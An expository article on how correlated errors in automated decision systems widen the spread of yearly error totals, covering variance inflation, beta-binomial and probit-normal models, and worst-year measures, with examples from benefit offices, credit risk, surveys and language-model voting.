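# Independent and Correlated Errors in Mass Automated Decisions: How Bad Can the Worst Year Be?

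## What does it mean for automated errors to be independent or correlated?

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes or helps make decisions about individual cases, such as benefit claims or loan applications. Every such system gets some cases wrong. Operators usually summarize its quality by its error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. The error rate is enough to predict how many errors an average year will bring, but predicting a bad year also requires knowing whether the errors are independent or correlated. Independent errors arise separately, each for its own reason, while correlated errors tend to occur together because something went wrong for many cases at once.

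### Two offices with the same error rate

Suppose two offices each decide one million benefit claims a year and get 0.1% of them wrong over the long run. Each office then makes an average of 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

In the caseworker office, 500 people decide 2,000 claims each. The average caseworker makes two errors a year, such as mistyping an income or overlooking a letter. An error by one caseworker doesn't change the chance of an error by another. In any year some caseworkers make more errors than average and others make fewer, and across 500 people these differences nearly cancel.

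In the program office, one program decides all million claims. Each year there is a nine-in-ten chance that it makes no errors. In the remaining years, a faulty update installed on 1 January causes the program to get one claim in a hundred wrong all year, which makes about 10,000 errors. The long-run average is again 1,000 errors a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which advises Australian government agencies, warns that because automation handles high volumes quickly, one error in a system's design or operation could produce a very large number of incorrect decisions.

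### Error rate, yearly total and error correlation

Give every case an error indicator, X, which equals 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate, p, is the long-run share of decisions that are wrong, here 0.001. It is also the expected value of each indicator. The yearly total, S, is the sum of the indicators over all N cases in the year. Its expected value takes one line:

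E[S] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[X_N] = N × p = 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

This holds for both offices, because the expected total is the sum of the expected values for each case, whether or not the cases are independent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state this rule and note that it doesn't require independence. LibreTexts' *Linearity of Expectation* illustrates it with two dice, whose sum averages 7 even if the dice are linked, as long as each die is fair. If the link makes both dice always show the same face, the average is still 7, but a 12 comes up one time in six instead of one time in thirty-six. Similarly, the program office averages as many errors as the caseworker office but is more likely to have a year with very many.

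The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the errors go together. It is the correlation between the error indicators of two different cases that the same system decides in the same period:

ρ = (P[both wrong] − p²) / (p(1 − p))

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives this formula for several AI agents working on one task, but the algebra is the same for any two indicators with the same error rate. In the caseworker office, the chance that two given claims are both wrong is p², or one in a million, so ρ is zero. In the program office, both can be wrong only in a bad year, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and ρ is about 0.009.

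That figure is negligible on the usual scale from 0 to 1, yet the yearly total in this office jumps between 0 and 10,000 errors. In the caseworker office, finding one error leaves the chance that the next claim is wrong at 0.1%. In the program office, a single error shows that the year is a bad one, which raises the chance for every other claim tenfold, to 1%. A million cases also form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance of the total.

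A common cause does not by itself make errors correlated in this sense. Imagine a program with a permanent flaw: it mishandles every claim from a person with two employers, and such claims arrive independently of each other at a rate of one in a thousand. All its errors have one cause, but the flaw is there every year and only the number of such claimants fluctuates, so the total stays close to 1,000 and ρ is zero. The faulty update is different because it is present in some years and absent in others. (There is a catch for an operator who is about to switch on a new program and does not know whether it has a lasting flaw. If the chance of one is one in ten, the first year's total is as uncertain as in the program office, although all later years will resemble the first.)

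The same calculation applies to banks when many borrowers may default together. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) gives each borrower a default indicator and treats defaults as independent given a shared, random default probability. It finds that the default probability and the default correlation matter most for the distribution of the number of defaults, except at the extreme percentile. The exception is important here because a very bad year is an extreme percentile. Two systems with the same p and ρ can still differ in how bad their worst years get.

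### Two ways to measure a bad year

The 1-in-100-year total is the yearly total that an operator has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. "Worst year" means this figure unless another level is given. The name comes from flood statistics, where it often misleads people because it suggests that the event happens at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. The calculation is 1 − 0.99³⁰, and it applies equally to an operator who runs a system for 30 years, provided that the years are independent of each other. Over ten years the chance is just under 10%.

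The 1-in-100-year total marks where the worst 1% of years begins. Expected shortfall is the average yearly total in that worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a simple method for calculating it, which is to sort the outcomes, take the chosen percentage of worst ones and average them. Ten invented years for each office can illustrate both measures, but a list that short requires a level of 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 100. The program in this list is a little more realistic than the one above because it makes a few hundred errors even in its good years.

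| Office | Ten yearly totals, sorted | Average | 1-in-5-year total | Expected shortfall (worst fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 951, 968, 979, 990, 997, 1,004, 1,012, 1,021, 1,033, 1,045 | 1,000 | 1,021 | 1,039 |
| Program | 210, 240, 260, 290, 310, 350, 390, 450, 1,500, 6,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 3,750 |

The 1-in-5-year total is the value that two of the ten years exceed. The program office looks safer by that measure, at 450 against 1,021, but expected shortfall reverses the order. If the last entry in the program's row were 60,000 instead of 6,000, its 1-in-5-year total would still be 450, while its expected shortfall would rise to 30,750. Acerbi and Tasche object to value at risk, the bankers' version of the 1-in-100-year total, because it is a threshold that does not reflect how serious the losses beyond it are. Moving to the 1-in-100 level leaves the same problem at a higher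 threshold. A fault with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 hardly changes the 1-in-100-year total, however many cases it would spoil.

No operator has a hundred comparable years on file, so both figures normally have to come from a model of how the errors arise.

### Many cases or many systems

The error correlation ρ describes how one system's errors on two different cases are related. Much of the writing on correlated errors in AI is instead about between-system correlation, the tendency of two systems to err on the same case. One can be high while the other is zero.

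Suppose two programs from different vendors both have the permanent flaw with two-employer claims. Each has a ρ of zero and makes a steady 1,000 errors a year, but they fail on the same claims, so comparing them reveals none of the errors. Now suppose two other programs suffer faulty updates, but never in the same year. Each has a ρ high enough to matter across a million cases, and each has terrible years. In those years the other program is right, so comparing them reveals every error. ρ therefore affects the yearly error total of an operator who relies on one system, while the correlation between systems determines whether adding a second system, or taking a vote among several, would help.

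Even a small correlation can make majority voting much less reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses a simple model in which all agents share one outcome with a probability equal to their correlation, and otherwise err independently. With eleven agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote fails about 6 times in a million if errors are independent. At a between-system correlation of 0.01, it fails about 500 times in a million, because one time in a hundred all eleven agents share an outcome that has a 5% chance of being wrong. The paper gives about 0.99 as the highest correlation at which this vote would fail no more than 3.4 times in a million. That cannot be right, because even if independent voting never failed, the correlation could be at most 0.00007 in this model. The paper's formula for the limit actually gives one minus the tolerable correlation.

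In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, which voting cannot correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds substantial agreement between models when both are wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that AI agents with the same base model may fail together, and add that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

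The debate about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, also concerns correlation between deciders. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when that algorithm is more accurate for any single user, and even without an unexpected shock. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is overblown in several respects. To the fear that a shared hiring algorithm will shut more people out of work, they reply that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without a job either way. This argument does not apply to the yearly total of errors, because nothing fixes the number of claims that an office decides wrongly in a year.

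### Caseworkers share causes too

Real caseworkers' errors would not be perfectly unrelated, as they are in the invented office, partly because people repeat themselves. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted small decision trees, flowcharts at most five questions deep, to the past decisions of individual judges. For most judges, the trees reproduced between 75% and 100% of the decisions, but a tree fitted to one judge did substantially worse on other judges' cases. The study measured consistency, not error. Still, if caseworkers are at all like judges, someone who misreads a rule will misread it wherever it applies, and most colleagues will not make the same mistake. In the invented office, that mistake could affect at most the 2,000 claims that one caseworker handles.

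Shared instructions remove this limit. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who care for someone and earn less than a set amount. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), staff guidance on how to average fluctuating earnings was faulty from April 2015 to September 2025. The government expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. Faulty guidance can therefore repeat an error on this scale even without a faulty program.

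The *Independent Review Carers Allowance Overpayments Report*, however, found that guidance from 2020 was inconsistent with the regulations, and that this guidance and the unclear regulations led to decisions that varied over time and between caseworkers. Some of the error was shared and some was individual, which probably makes the errors less correlated than those of a program that applies one wrong rule to every case.

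Underpayments of the British State Pension also had common causes. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* traced them to complex rules, outdated IT, instructions that staff found hard to use and a lack of training on complex cases. While such conditions stay the same, they raise everyone's error rate without making one year much worse than another, as the permanent flaw does in a program. But a rewritten instruction that reaches all staff on the same day can act like the faulty update.

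## How much does a small correlation widen the spread of yearly failures?

The simplest model of the yearly total is the binomial model, in which every decision fails independently with the same probability p. The invented caseworker office fits it. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent quantities simply add up. One error indicator has a variance of p(1 − p), so a million independent ones give:

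Var(S) = N × p(1 − p) = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 32 errors. At this volume the binomial distribution is close to the normal distribution, in which 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The 1-in-100-year total is therefore about 1,074, only 7% above an average year. The probability of a year with 1,200 errors is less than one in a billion.

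The total is this steady because the volume is large. If the caseload grows a hundredfold, the total's average and variance both grow a hundredfold, but its standard deviation grows only tenfold. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year averages 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, or 32% of the average. At one million decisions the standard deviation is 3.2% of the average, and at 100 million it is 0.3%.

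### Counting the pairs

Correlation adds a term to the variance for every pair of cases. With only two cases, the formula is:

Var(X₁ + X₂) = Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂)

Cov stands for the covariance, which is P[both wrong] − p². This is the numerator in the definition of ρ, so the covariance equals ρp(1 − p), and it is zero if the errors are independent. With N cases there are N variances. There are also N(N − 1) covariances, since each of the N cases pairs with N − 1 others. (This counts every pair twice, once in each order, which accounts for the 2 in the formula above.) Adding everything up gives:

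Var(S) = N × p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × ρp(1 − p)

Var(S) = N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation. It can be large even when ρ is tiny, because the total variance for a million cases is the sum of a million variances and almost a trillion covariances. If ρ is one in a million, each covariance is a millionth of a variance, but together the covariances add as much as the variances do, so the total variance doubles.

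| Error correlation ρ | Chance that a second case is wrong, given that a first one is | Variance inflation | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000% | 1 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1001% | 2 | 45 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1010% | 11 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1100% | 101 | 318 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1999% | 1,001 | 1,000 |

The second column shows how weak these correlations are. At a correlation of one in 10,000, finding one error raises the chance that another given case is wrong from 0.10% to 0.11%. Nobody reviewing cases one at a time would notice that difference, but it makes the spread of the yearly total ten times as wide as under the binomial model. A total of 1,200, practically impossible under that model, is then less than one standard deviation above the average.

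The program office, with a ρ of about 0.009, lies beyond the end of the table. The formula gives it a standard deviation of about 3,000. A direct calculation agrees: a total that is 0 in nine years out of ten and about 10,000 in the tenth also has a standard deviation of about 3,000. (The standard deviation doesn't determine the 1-in-100-year total, which also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.)

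The correlation can differ from pair to pair. In a foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), the statistician Maurice Kendall derives the same factor by counting pairs, with ρ as their average correlation. A strong correlation within a small part of the caseload can therefore widen the spread as much as a weak one across all of it. Suppose that all claims have the same error rate and that errors are correlated only within one group of 10,000 claims, where ρ is 0.1. Only about one pair in 10,000 lies inside the group, so the average correlation over all pairs is 0.00001, and the standard deviation is again 105.

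### Why more volume stops helping

Dividing the yearly total by N gives the share of decisions that are wrong in that year. Its variance is:

Var(S/N) = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the standard deviation of the share falls towards √(ρp(1 − p)) but never below it. With a ρ of one in 10,000, this limit is 0.032 percentage points, about a third of the error rate.

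A system that decides ten million cases a year at the same error rate averages 10,000 errors. The next table compares it with the system that decides one million and also shows each standard deviation as a percentage of the average total.

| Error correlation ρ | One million decisions | Ten million decisions | Limit for very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (1.0%) | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 45 (4.5%) | 331 (3.3%) | 3.2% |
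| 1 in 100,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 1,004 (10.0%) | 10.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 318 (31.8%) | 3,162 (31.6%) | 31.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 9,995 (100%) | 100% |

Without correlation, ten times the volume cuts the relative spread by two thirds, but with a ρ of one in 100,000 or more, it hardly changes the spread. The two terms in the brackets are about equal when N is 1/ρ, so at a ρ of one in 100,000, increasing the volume beyond a few hundred thousand cases reduces the relative spread only a little further.

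Below that volume, the correlation is hard to see. With a ρ of one in 10,000, the variance inflation is 1.1 in a trial run of 1,000 cases and 101 when the system goes live with a million. An operator who finds that errors in the trial varied about as much as the binomial model predicts has therefore learned very little about the spread at full volume.

All this assumes that the extra nine million cases go through the same program and share its faults. If nine other systems of the same size handled them instead, and the faults of all ten systems were unrelated, nine tenths of the pairs of cases would be uncorrelated. With a ρ of one in 1,000 inside each system, the standard deviation of the combined total would be about 3,162 instead of 9,995. The relative spread falls as the number of separate sources of error grows, and adding cases to one system doesn't increase that number.

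Pooling reports from several AI agents has the same limit. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate each company's revenue, then combined the estimates with a formula that treated them as independent. With one report per company, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from the same evidence, they contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 reports that each had their own independent evidence, they contained it 93% of the time. The correlation here is between reports on the same company, so it differs from ρ, but the algebra is the same. Adding reports averages out only the errors that are independent between reports. Errors in the shared evidence remain, as do shared misreadings. In Bara's experiment, the model's errors in reading the same evidence had a correlation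 of about 0.72.

### The same factor in surveys and medical trials

Survey statisticians have worked with this formula for decades. Visiting households scattered across a whole country is expensive, so interviewers usually go to a limited number of areas and question several households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, which makes the results less precise than those from a random sample of the same size. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in 1965 for the ratio between the two variances. With b households in each area, the design effect of this clustering is 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between households in the same area. (Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.)

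Kalton and colleagues put ρ near zero for characteristics such as age and sex, and at 0.03 to 0.05 for some others. It can be high for access to a village clinic, which either everyone has or nobody does. With 20 households per area, a ρ of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance (a design effect of 1.95). A survey can make up for this with about twice as many interviews, provided they are in new areas. A program that decides every claim turns the whole year into one cluster of a million cases, and the same ρ would then multiply the variance by about 50,000.

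Kish and colleagues analysed eight fertility surveys from five countries to find a figure that planners could carry over from one survey to the next. They recommended the correlation, ρ, over the design effect, which depends too heavily on cluster size. In one of their examples, a design effect of 5.9 with 50 people per cluster falls to about 2.1 for a subgroup with 10 per cluster. By the same reasoning, an operator who plans to expand should estimate ρ and recalculate the variance inflation for the new volume. But a value of ρ for one type of error may be useless for another, since Kish and colleagues found that ρ could differ by a factor of 100 between variables in the same survey. Kalton and colleagues add that ρ is often lower in larger clusters because they are more diverse.

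The survey formulas also cover clusters of unequal size, which is useful when shared faults last for less than a year. Suppose that each month has its own faults, unrelated to those of other months, so that ρ is one in 1,000 within a month and zero between months. If the million claims are spread evenly over the year, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 290, compared with 1,000 if the faults lasted all year. If half of the claims arrive in January and the rest are spread evenly over the other months, it rises to about 523. An extension by Holt, which Kalton and colleagues describe, accounts for this by replacing b with an average that weights each cluster by its size. With the January peak, this average is 272,727 claims, compared with a plain monthly average of 83,333. A busy season therefore makes the yearly total less predictable even if the program's error rate stays the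 same.

Outside survey work, the more common term is overdispersion, which means that data vary more than a model such as the binomial allows. *On variable selection in joint modeling of mean and dispersion* (2021) cites McCullagh and Nelder's view that clustering is its simplest and most common cause. John, Bang and colleagues (2026) study medical trials in which a single patient tries two treatments repeatedly, in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials*. To pool results across patients, they divide the weight of each patient's n comparisons by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Patients typically contribute seven comparisons or fewer, so the correction is moderate even when ρ is large.

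The factor also appears in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), as part of the variance of the beta-binomial distribution. The paper describes this distribution as a count of successes among independent trials whose success probabilities come from a beta distribution. Read literally, this could mean that each trial has its own probability, but then there would be no overdispersion. The factor appears only if all the trials in a group share one random probability, as in John and colleagues' model, where each patient has one probability.

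### Harder cases do not widen the spread by themselves

This confusion is common, and it matters for automated decisions because real cases vary in difficulty. A claim from someone with one steady job is easier to decide than a claim from someone with three irregular ones. If errors are otherwise independent, these differences don't make the yearly total of errors less predictable.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million claims are hard, with an error rate of 0.91%, and the other 900,000 are easy, with an error rate of 0.01%. The average year then has 910 + 90 = 1,000 errors, as before. For independent cases with unequal error rates pᵢ and average p, Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the variance:

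Var(S) = N p(1 − p) − Σ(pᵢ − p)²

The last term is subtracted, so unequal difficulty can only lower the variance. Here the variance falls from 999 to about 992, and the standard deviation from 31.6 to 31.5. Individual outcomes become less uncertain as the error rates differ more. In the extreme case, if 1,000 particular claims were certain to go wrong and all others were certain to be right, the total would be exactly 1,000 every year.

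Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, note that many authors have called this result surprising. Malva, Mendonça and colleagues prove it using only elementary algebra. The variance is Np − Σpᵢ², and when the pᵢ have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the variance is largest then. Tang and Tang report a stronger result by Wassily Hoeffding. For any total at or above the average, the chance of exceeding it is no greater with unequal error rates than under the binomial model. The binomial figure of 1,074 is therefore a safe upper estimate of the 1-in-100-year total when difficulty varies, as long as the errors are independent.

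So far the caseload has contained exactly 100,000 hard claims every year. In practice the number would vary a little, even if each claim independently had a one-in-ten chance of being hard. In that case, the variation adds back exactly the 7 units of variance that unequal difficulty removed, and the total number of failures is binomial again. Gherardi (2024), in *No binomial overdispersion from variations at the individual level*, proves this in general, with the example of how many animals survive a year. Differences in age, sex or weight between animals leave the count binomial if each animal's chance of survival is an independent draw from the same distribution. Weather and food supply can produce overdispersion because they change from year to year and affect all the animals together.

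The German statistician Wilhelm Lexis studied the same distinction in the nineteenth century. The encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm* explains that a series of samples shows what Lexis called "supernormal" dispersion when the probability is the same within each sample but differs from one sample to the next.

A shift in the mix of cases can raise an automated system's errors for a whole year. A recession might bring in many people with irregular incomes, or a change in the law might make a whole category of claims more complicated. Suppose that 5% of claims are hard in half of all years and 15% in the other half. The program's accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same, but it averages 550 errors in the easier years and 1,450 in the harder ones. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about 451, which corresponds to a ρ of about one in 5,000. Even if the share of hard claims is either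 9% or 11%, at random each year, the standard deviation is about 95, three times the binomial figure.

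## What happens when the error rate itself changes from year to year?

A program's error rate varies from year to year if a faulty update or a shift in the caseload can raise it for a whole year. The mixture model represents this by drawing an error rate Q at random for each year, then letting every case in that year fail independently with probability Q. The long-run error rate p is the average of Q over many years.

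Two earlier examples have this form. In the program office, Q is 0 in nine years out of ten and 1% in the tenth. In the other, Q is 0.055% when the share of hard claims is 5% and 0.145% when it is 15%. The binomial model is the special case in which Q is 0.1% every year.

Cases fail independently once the year's error rate, Q, is fixed, but their errors are correlated for anyone who does not know Q, because each error is evidence of a high rate.

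### How general the model is

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that the model often fits even when errors are linked in ways that look nothing like a yearly draw. The theorem requires the cases to be interchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong decisions. If the cases are interchangeable, and would remain so however many more arrived, the errors behave exactly as if someone had drawn one error rate, Q, at random and every case had failed independently at that rate. An operator can therefore use a mixture model without knowing what links the errors. However, the theorem doesn't determine how Q is distributed, and the size of the worst year depends on that distribution.

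Cases can differ in difficulty and still be interchangeable, as long as their order doesn't indicate which ones are hard. Claims from different dates may not be interchangeable, because two from the same week are more likely to share a fault than two from opposite ends of the year. The model must then use shorter periods, each with its own error rate.

The condition about further cases excludes some odd arrangements, such as an office that gets exactly 1,000 of the million decisions wrong every year, with every set of 1,000 claims equally likely to be the set decided wrongly. These claims are interchangeable, but each error makes the others slightly less likely, so ρ is about minus one in a million. No mixture model can reproduce this, because the correlation in a mixture is never negative, as *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* points out. A fixed quota of errors is hard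 to imagine in a program that could go on deciding claims indefinitely.

### From the varying rate to the error correlation

In a year with rate Q, two given cases both go wrong with probability Q². Over all years, the probability that both are wrong is therefore the average of Q², and the definition of ρ becomes:

ρ = (E[Q²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = Var(Q) / (p(1 − p))

The error correlation is therefore the variance of the yearly error rate divided by the variance of a single error indicator. In the program office, Var(Q) is 0.1 × 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000009, so ρ is again about 0.009.

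Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, writes the variance of the total in terms of Q. The paper is about borrowers who default, but the formula is the same for errors:

Var(S) = N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) Var(Q)

The first term is the binomial variance. The second comes from the changing error rate, and adding more cases does not average out this variation because all the cases in a year share the same Q.

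Var(Q) has to measure how much the shared rate varies from one period to the next, which is easy to confuse with how much individual cases differ. In *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2023) predicted a default probability for each of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan and used the spread of these probabilities as the distribution of the common rate Q. That spread measures differences between customers, and Gherardi proved that such differences leave the count binomial if they are independent. The data cover only a single month's defaults, so they cannot show how much the rate changes from month to month.

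### Real changes and unknown flaws

The error rate can change from year to year because the vendor releases a new version, an agency that supplies data alters its records, or the caseload shifts. An operator can also be unsure of a rate that never changes, as with a new program that may or may not have a lasting flaw. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not.

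Whether the fault comes from a yearly update or a lasting flaw makes no difference to the first year's total, but it matters greatly over ten years. If each year has its own independent one-in-ten chance of a faulty update, the probability of five or more bad years is about 0.2%. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of a lasting flaw that nobody repairs, the probability that all ten years are bad is 10%. The operator can detect a lasting flaw from the first year's results, though, whereas those results don't help predict whether next year's update will be faulty.

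A risk estimate made before the system goes live has to include both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an operator thinks that the long-run error rate of a new program is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%. The yearly rate will also vary around this level, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. The uncertainty about the level has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the variances add up:

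Standard deviation of Q = √(0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.058 percentage points

That is about 583 errors a year, and it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.00034. An operator who counted only the real year-to-year changes would arrive at a ρ of 0.00009, almost four times too low. (In this use, ρ partly describes what the operator knows, so it falls as results come in.)

In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two often coexist and interact, and give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies, but engineers know its long-term statistics only from a limited record, so their model of the variation is also uncertain.

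Safety engineers have a similar concern when they calculate how likely a plant is to fail. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes "objective" dependence, in which components fail together, from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between the estimates of their failure probabilities. If engineers use one uncertain estimate for ten identical valves and it is too low, it is too low for all ten. Guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, also covers this "state-of-knowledge correlation". Similarly, when an operator applies one estimated error rate to a million claims, any mistake in the estimate applies to all of them.

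### The beta-binomial model

To calculate a worst year, the operator has to choose a distribution for Q. The most common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1). Written in terms of the error rate and the error correlation, the parameters are:

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ

b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The yearly total then follows the beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k errors is:

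P(S = k) = C(N, k) × B(k + a, N − k + b) / B(a, b)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N, and B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate directly. In this model, the chance that the next case is wrong after k errors in the first n cases of a year is (a + k)/(a + b + n). With a ρ of one in 1,000, a + b is 999, so ten errors in the first 1,000 cases raise the chance that the next case is wrong from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

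The shape of the distribution depends mainly on a, which is close to p/ρ when ρ is small. If ρ is well below the average error rate p, a is large and most years have rates fairly near the average. If ρ equals p, a is about 1 and rates near zero are the most likely. If ρ is larger still, most years have rates close to zero, and a few years with much higher rates bring the average up to p.

*VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks* (Frey and McNeil, 2002) shows that, for a large caseload, a high percentile of the total number of errors is approximately N times the same percentile of the error rate Q, and that the same holds for expected shortfall. With a ρ of one in 10,000, the rate exceeds 0.188% in 1% of years, so the 1-in-100-year total is about 1,880 errors. Chance in individual cases adds only about four errors to this figure.

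With a ρ of one in 1,000, the total nearly follows an exponential distribution, so you can calculate its values without special software. The median is the average (1,000 errors) times the natural logarithm of 2, or 693. The 1-in-100-year value is the average times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4,600. The following table gives the results for a million decisions a year and an error rate of 0.1%.

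| Error correlation ρ | Median yearly total | Share of years below 1,000 | 1-in-100-year total | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binomial model) | 1,000 | 50% | 1,074 | 1,085 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 967 | 54% | 1,880 | 2,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 63% | 4,600 | 5,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 83% | 15,900 | 23,500 |

### The quiet typical year

All four systems in the table average 1,000 errors a year, but the one with the worst bad years also has the fewest errors in a typical year. At a ρ of one in 100, about 40% of years have no errors, half have six or fewer, and two-thirds have fewer than 100. The average still reaches 1,000 because a few years have far more errors than that.

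This can mislead an operator who judges a system by its record. If the years are independent, such a system has about a one-in-eight chance of making fewer than 100 errors in each of its first five years. Its record would then look at least ten times better than the caseworker office's, even though the two have the same long-run error rate and the system's 1-in-100-year total is about fifteen times as high. A short record can therefore understate both the average and the spread, and estimating ρ from it is harder still.

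Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024), in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, prove that in mixture models for loans, the total loss becomes riskier if defaults depend more strongly on a common factor while each borrower's average default probability stays the same. The result holds for a family of risk measures that includes expected shortfall but not the 1-in-100-year total. In the extreme case where ρ is 1, the program gets every decision wrong in one year out of 1,000 and every decision right in all other years. The average is still 1,000 errors a year, but the 1-in-100-year total is zero, while the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years is 100,000.

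Increasing the correlation first makes the typical year look safer, and increasing it enough makes the 1-in-100-year total look safer too.

### How often the rate changes

The table assumes a single error rate for the whole year. If the rate is instead drawn independently each month, good and bad months partly offset each other. With a ρ of one in 1,000 within each month, the 1-in-100-year total falls from 4,600 to about 1,795. The next table keeps ρ the same within each period and changes only the period's length.

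| A new, independent rate applies | 1-in-100-year total |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 4,600 |
| Every six months | 3,320 |
| Every three months | 2,510 |
| Every month | 1,795 |
| Every week | 1,360 |
| Every day | 1,150 |

If the error rate were redrawn for every case, the total would fall to the binomial figure of 1,074, because no two cases would share a rate.

When the error rate changes monthly, only about one pair of cases in twelve falls within the same month, so a ρ of 0.001 within each month averages about 0.00008 over all pairs in the year. A beta-binomial model with one rate per year and this lower ρ gives nearly the same distribution. This conversion helps two operators compare their figures, since a ρ of 0.001 is much more dangerous if it applies to a whole year than if it applies to a month.

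However, a monthly release may not bring an entirely new error rate, because a flaw can survive from one version to the next. Suppose that half of the variance of the rate comes from flaws that last all year and half from flaws that are unrelated from month to month. The standard deviation of the yearly total is then about 736 errors, much closer to the 1,000 for a rate that lasts all year than to the 290 for rates that are entirely new each month.

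### Other distributions for the rate

The beta distribution is convenient, but de Finetti's theorem gives no reason to prefer it. Two common alternatives convert a normally distributed variable into a rate between 0 and 1.

The probit-normal model, also known as the Vasicek model, gives every case a hidden score:

Scoreᵢ = √r × V + √(1 − r) × εᵢ

V is a common factor that affects all cases in the year, and εᵢ belongs to case i alone. All of them are independent standard normal variables. A decision is wrong if its score falls below a threshold c. For an error rate of 0.1%, c is −3.09, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 0.1% of the time. Once V is fixed, the cases are independent, and the error rate for the year is:

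Q = Φ((c − √r × V) / √(1 − r))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A low value of V pushes all the scores down and raises the error rate. In the worst 1% of years, V is below −2.33. With an r of 0.065, this value of V gives:

Q = Φ((−3.09 + 0.254 × 2.33) / 0.967) = Φ(−2.58) = 0.49%

The 1-in-100-year total is therefore about 4,900.

The parameter r is the correlation between the hidden scores, and it can be far larger than the error correlation ρ. Palaisti gives the conversion, which requires the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below c. At an error rate of 0.1%, an r of 0.065 corresponds to a ρ of 0.001, and an r of 0.26 to a ρ of 0.01. The conversion also depends on the error rate, so at 5% the same r of 0.065 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.016.

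Frey and McNeil warn against confusing the two correlations, and against choosing a model by fixing r. They simulated 1,000 borrowers, each with a 5% probability of default, and set r to 0.10. With normally distributed scores, the 99th percentile of the number of defaults was 170. They then replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme scores more likely to occur together. The 99th percentile rose to 320, although the average number of defaults and r were unchanged.

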